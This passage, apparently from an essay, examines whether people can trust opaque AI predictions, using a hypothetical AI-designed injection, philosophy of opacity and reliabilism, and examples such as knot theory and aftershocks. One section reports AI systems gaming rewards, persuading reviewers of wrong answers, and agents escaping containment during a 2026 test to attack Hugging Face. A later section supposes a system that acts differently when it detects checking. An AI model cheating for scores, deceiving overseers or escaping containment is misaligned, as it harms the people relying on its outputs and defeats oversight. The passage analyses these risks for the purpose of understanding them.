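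An explanation would not guarantee safety either. In 1971, researchers worked out how aspirin relieves pain, but doctors took about another decade to link the drug to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children.

### Trusting a process nobody can follow

Doctors who can't explain how lithium works can still read the trials that support it, but people may be unable to follow the reasoning behind a computer's prediction at all. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know everything in it that bears on whether to believe the result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all this. Most computer simulations are essentially opaque to people, because no group of people could work through the steps. People therefore have to evaluate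 methods that exceed their own abilities, a problem Humphreys calls the "anthropocentric predicament".

Opacity differs from xenocomplexity because it concerns how an answer is reached, not the answer itself. Philosophers dispute its exact definition. Under Humphreys's definition, a process is opaque even to someone who knows every relevant step but one. This is one reason to agree with San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, that opacity comes in degrees. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, considers Humphreys's definition too narrow.

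Humphreys identified the problem but didn't offer a solution. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) propose one called computational reliabilism. It is based on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Goldman compared this to making espresso. A bad machine may produce a good cup by luck, and that cup tastes just as good as one from a reliable machine, but the reliable machine will probably make the next cup good too. Durán and Formanek argue that researchers are likewise justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, even though they can't follow its steps.

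Researchers also need reasons to think that it is reliable, and Durán and Formanek describe four kinds. Applied to the prediction that the injection will do no harm after 25 years, none of them gives much support:

| Evidence of reliability | What it involves | What it shows about the injection |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Checking that the program does its sums correctly, and comparing its results with measurements | The sums may be right, but there are no measurements after 25 years |
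| Robustness | Seeing whether differently built models agree | AI systems that learned from the same papers may share a mistake |
| Track record | Using methods that have worked before | Nobody has made a thousand changes to a patient's cells before |
| Expert judgement | Asking specialists whether the assumptions and results are sensible | The specialists don't know why the injection works |

Robustness can be good evidence when the models really are different. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other treated the population as groups linked by travel. The simulations agreed closely about when the epidemic would peak, though the group simulation had 5–10% more of the population falling ill. Researchers could explain that difference because they knew what each simulation left out. They could not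 explain a disagreement about the injection between two opaque systems in this way.

Durán and Formanek accept that a method with a good record in one field may be unreliable in another. They note that climate scientists rely heavily on expert judgement because they have too little data to validate their models fully. Durán and Formanek's theory explains how people can reasonably trust a process they can't follow, but the prediction about the injection does not yet meet the theory's standards.

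### Finding a claim and justifying it

Opacity matters much less if people use an AI system only to suggest ideas. Duede (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that scientists can use a completely opaque network to find a claim and then justify it by other means.

Duede's clearest example comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians wondered whether a knot's geometry was related to its signature, a whole number that comes from algebra. A neural network that saw only geometric measurements predicted the signature correctly about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The mathematicians found that three of the measurements mattered most and combined them into a new quantity, the slope. They made a conjecture, found cases that broke it, and corrected it to

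|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / r³,

where c is a constant, the volume is that of the space around the knot, and r measures how narrow that space becomes. They then proved it. The proof doesn't mention the network, so nobody has to trust the network to believe the theorem.

Another example is predicting where aftershocks will follow an earthquake. Given one place that had an aftershock and one that didn't, a network gave the higher score to the right place 85% of the time, compared with 58% for the best existing theory. Researchers then found three known physical quantities that accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network's score with a formula that had two adjustable numbers, compared with the network's 13,451.

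Duede accepts that opacity matters when a network's output is itself the finding, as with a protein structure from AlphaFold. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) objects that discovery and justification are hard to separate, because scientists need some idea of a system's reliability even to decide which of its suggestions to pursue. This is true, but pursuing a bad suggestion usually only wastes some research effort.

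The injection involves both uses. The AI proposed it, and the trial showed its benefits without relying on the AI's output. But no such evidence supports the AI's prediction that it will cause no late harm, so a doctor who relies on that prediction is treating the AI's output as the finding. Duede's argument is a good reason to put the injection into a trial, but not to give it to millions of people. When mathematicians disagreed about publishing the Riemann proof before anyone understood it, Lean could at least check the proof.

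### Intellectual debt

Zittrain (2022) also uses aspirin as an example in *Intellectual Debt*, but as a warning. He calls using an answer without learning why it works taking on intellectual debt, which can be worthwhile, like borrowing money. He thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody could explain it, and he sees no need for a theory of why an AI's recipe for peanut butter and banana pizza tastes good. He worries more about what happens as these debts accumulate.

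One danger is that unexplained answers will interact. In 2011 a biologist noticed that an ordinary used book about flies was on sale at Amazon for more than $1.7 million. One seller's software set its price at 99.83% of a rival's, while the rival's set its price at 127.059% of the first seller's. Each round of changes therefore multiplied the price by

0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268.

At that rate, a $50 book passes $1.7 million after 44 rounds. This was predictable to anyone who saw both rules, but it wouldn't have been if two opaque networks had set the prices.

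Medical treatments pose the same problem on a larger scale. Twenty treatments can be combined in 190 pairs, or in more than a million ways if patients can take any number of them together. Doctors can't run a trial of every combination, so they rely partly on knowing how treatments work. For example, they know to be careful with two drugs that both thin the blood. A person who has the injection at 40 will probably take many other drugs later, including some that don't exist yet, and doctors wouldn't know which ones to avoid.

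An explanation also helps people tell when an answer will stop working. Penicillin kills bacteria by preventing them from building cell walls, so doctors know that it won't work on bacteria that have no walls. Without an explanation, the limits of an answer can come as a surprise. Zittrain describes how MIT students changed a photograph of a cat in ways that people couldn't see, after which Google's image-recognition network classified it as guacamole with high confidence. People couldn't have predicted this error from the network's good record on ordinary photographs.

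Even a partial explanation of how the injection works would help. If researchers knew that it let old cells keep dividing, they would watch for tumours. If they knew that it cleared out damaged cells, they might check whether wounds still healed. They might find a clue by looking inside the AI for the concepts it used, as Pierucci and colleagues propose doing with language models.

Zittrain also fears that companies will be satisfied with answers that sell, and that fewer scientists will look for the reasons behind them. He suggests keeping a public record of where society relies on unexplained answers, and depositing the data and algorithms where academics can study them. This would make it more likely that someone eventually explains the injection.

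### When the AI may have learned to look right

Lithium is a natural element that nobody designed to pass a clinical trial. But an AI system learns from whatever its developers can measure and reward, such as strong muscles after five years, long-lived mice or the approval of expert reviewers. Developers can't measure today whether people will have a brain disease in 25 years, so a design that kills people decades later would get the same reward as a safe one.

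This can go wrong even if the AI is honest. Steroid tablets quickly relieve many kinds of inflammation but can thin the bones over several years. An AI rewarded for how patients felt after a month would learn to overprescribe steroids.

Training can also make wrong answers more convincing. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested language models before and after training on human feedback, giving people a few minutes to judge each answer. The training made the models better at winning approval but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 on programming problems. These models were much weaker than today's, and judges with more time might have caught more mistakes.

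Paul Christiano, who helped to invent this kind of training, gave a much broader warning in a lecture in Toronto on 9 November 2026. He said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", meaning that AI systems would pursue their own goals and nobody could stop them. Wiblin (2026) summarises the reasoning in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Training produces models that seek high scores, and they increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

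Christiano's main example was an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left the environment meant to contain them during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* (2026). Christiano said they were cheating to get a good mark. The agents had been set a hacking task, so the incident is only indirect evidence about a system that designs medicines, but it shows that capable agents can pursue a score in ways their developers never wanted.

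The size of the risk is very uncertain. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that Christiano called any figure a subjective opinion. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three. Some researchers are more optimistic. In March 2026 Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quoted Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had left a job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough. One of his reasons is that developers can learn from repeated failures. That is a reasonable hope for faults that show up quickly, but with the injection nobody would notice the mistake for 25 years.

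### What a good record can show

The AI that designed the injection might have an excellent record on questions people can check. That record is a reason to trust it on other questions only if it behaves the same way on both kinds.

Suppose there are two kinds of system. A truth-seeking system is right 99% of the time on every question. An approval-seeking system is right 99% of the time when people can check the answer, but only 50% of the time when they can't. After 1,000 checked answers, either kind would have about 990 right, so the record can't tell them apart. If h is the probability that the system is truth-seeking, the probability that its prediction of no late harm is right is

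0.99h + 0.5(1 − h).

This is 89% if h is 80%, and 60% if h is 20%. Another million checked answers would not change either figure. The record rules out an incompetent system, but people would have to estimate h from other evidence, such as how the developers trained the system.

They could also ask questions that the system can't recognise as checkable. A hospital with private records going back 30 years could ask it to predict the late effects of drugs that patients started taking then. If an approval-seeking system took these questions to be uncheckable, it would be right only half the time. Ten correct predictions out of ten would raise h from 20% to more than 99%.

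That would be strong evidence, but the system might detect that it was being tested, or have seen similar records in training. Even a truth-seeking system may be reliable about ordinary drugs but wrong about an injection that resembles none of them.

Having other AI systems check or debate the prediction would help less if they had learned from the same kinds of reward. But people may have little choice. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano predicts that much of AI development will soon be "extremely hard" for people to follow, so they will have to rely on AI to review AI.

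### Conditions that both sides can accept

Supporters and critics of unexplained answers largely agree about when it is safe to use one. London wants trials before a system enters use and audits afterwards. Durán and Formanek look for evidence from outside the opaque process. Zittrain is comfortable with unexplained answers when little is at stake, and wants a record of where people use them. It also helps if people can reverse a decision, because a mistake they can undo costs less. The radio circuits that Sengupta's group designed with AI meet all of these conditions, while the injection does not:

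| Condition | Radio circuit | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | Engineers simulate the circuit and measure the finished chip | The trial checked the benefits but not the late harm |
| Reversibility | Engineers can replace the chip | Nobody can undo the changes to the cells |
| Small stakes at first | The maker can start with a few chips | Possible, but only if very few people have it for 25 years |
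| Monitoring | Many faults show up in testing or early use | Possible, but the warning comes too late for those already treated |

The injection can't be reversed, and nobody has independently checked the most important claim about it. Starting small and monitoring patients would protect people only if doctors waited for the results before treating more. Suppose 1,000 people have the injection in the first year and the total doubles every year. After 20 years, more than a billion people will have had it, and the first deaths will still be five years away. If doctors stopped at 1,000 and waited, the same mistake would kill 1,000 people.

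Waiting 25 years would also do harm if the injection is safe, because everyone who grows old in the meantime would lose about ten years of life. A 40-year-old who would otherwise live to 80 might not want to wait. The injection would add ten years if the AI is right and take away 15 if it is wrong, so on average it would add years of life if the AI has more than a 60% chance of being right. Someone who put h at 80% could reasonably accept the injection, but someone who put h at 20% would not expect to gain from it.

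A government would have more reason to be cautious, even with the same estimates. If a billion people had many different treatments, each with an independent 11% chance of a fatal flaw, about 110 million would probably die early. If they all had the same injection, the expected number of early deaths would be the same, but there would be an 11% chance that all billion would die early.

It would be more reasonable to begin with people in their eighties. They could benefit within a few years, and few of them would live long enough to suffer the late harm. For that reason, treating them would reveal almost nothing about the risk to a 40-year-old. Researchers would still need to follow a small group of younger volunteers for many years, unless they found out how the injection works.

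The AI might also be able to design a daily pill whose effects on the cells wear off when the patient stops taking it. Doctors could then withdraw it at the first sign of harm. This would be an improvement, but the treatment still would not be fully reversible, because some of the harm a drug causes can appear long after it is stopped. Some daughters of women who took DES while pregnant developed cancer many years after their mothers had stopped taking the drug.
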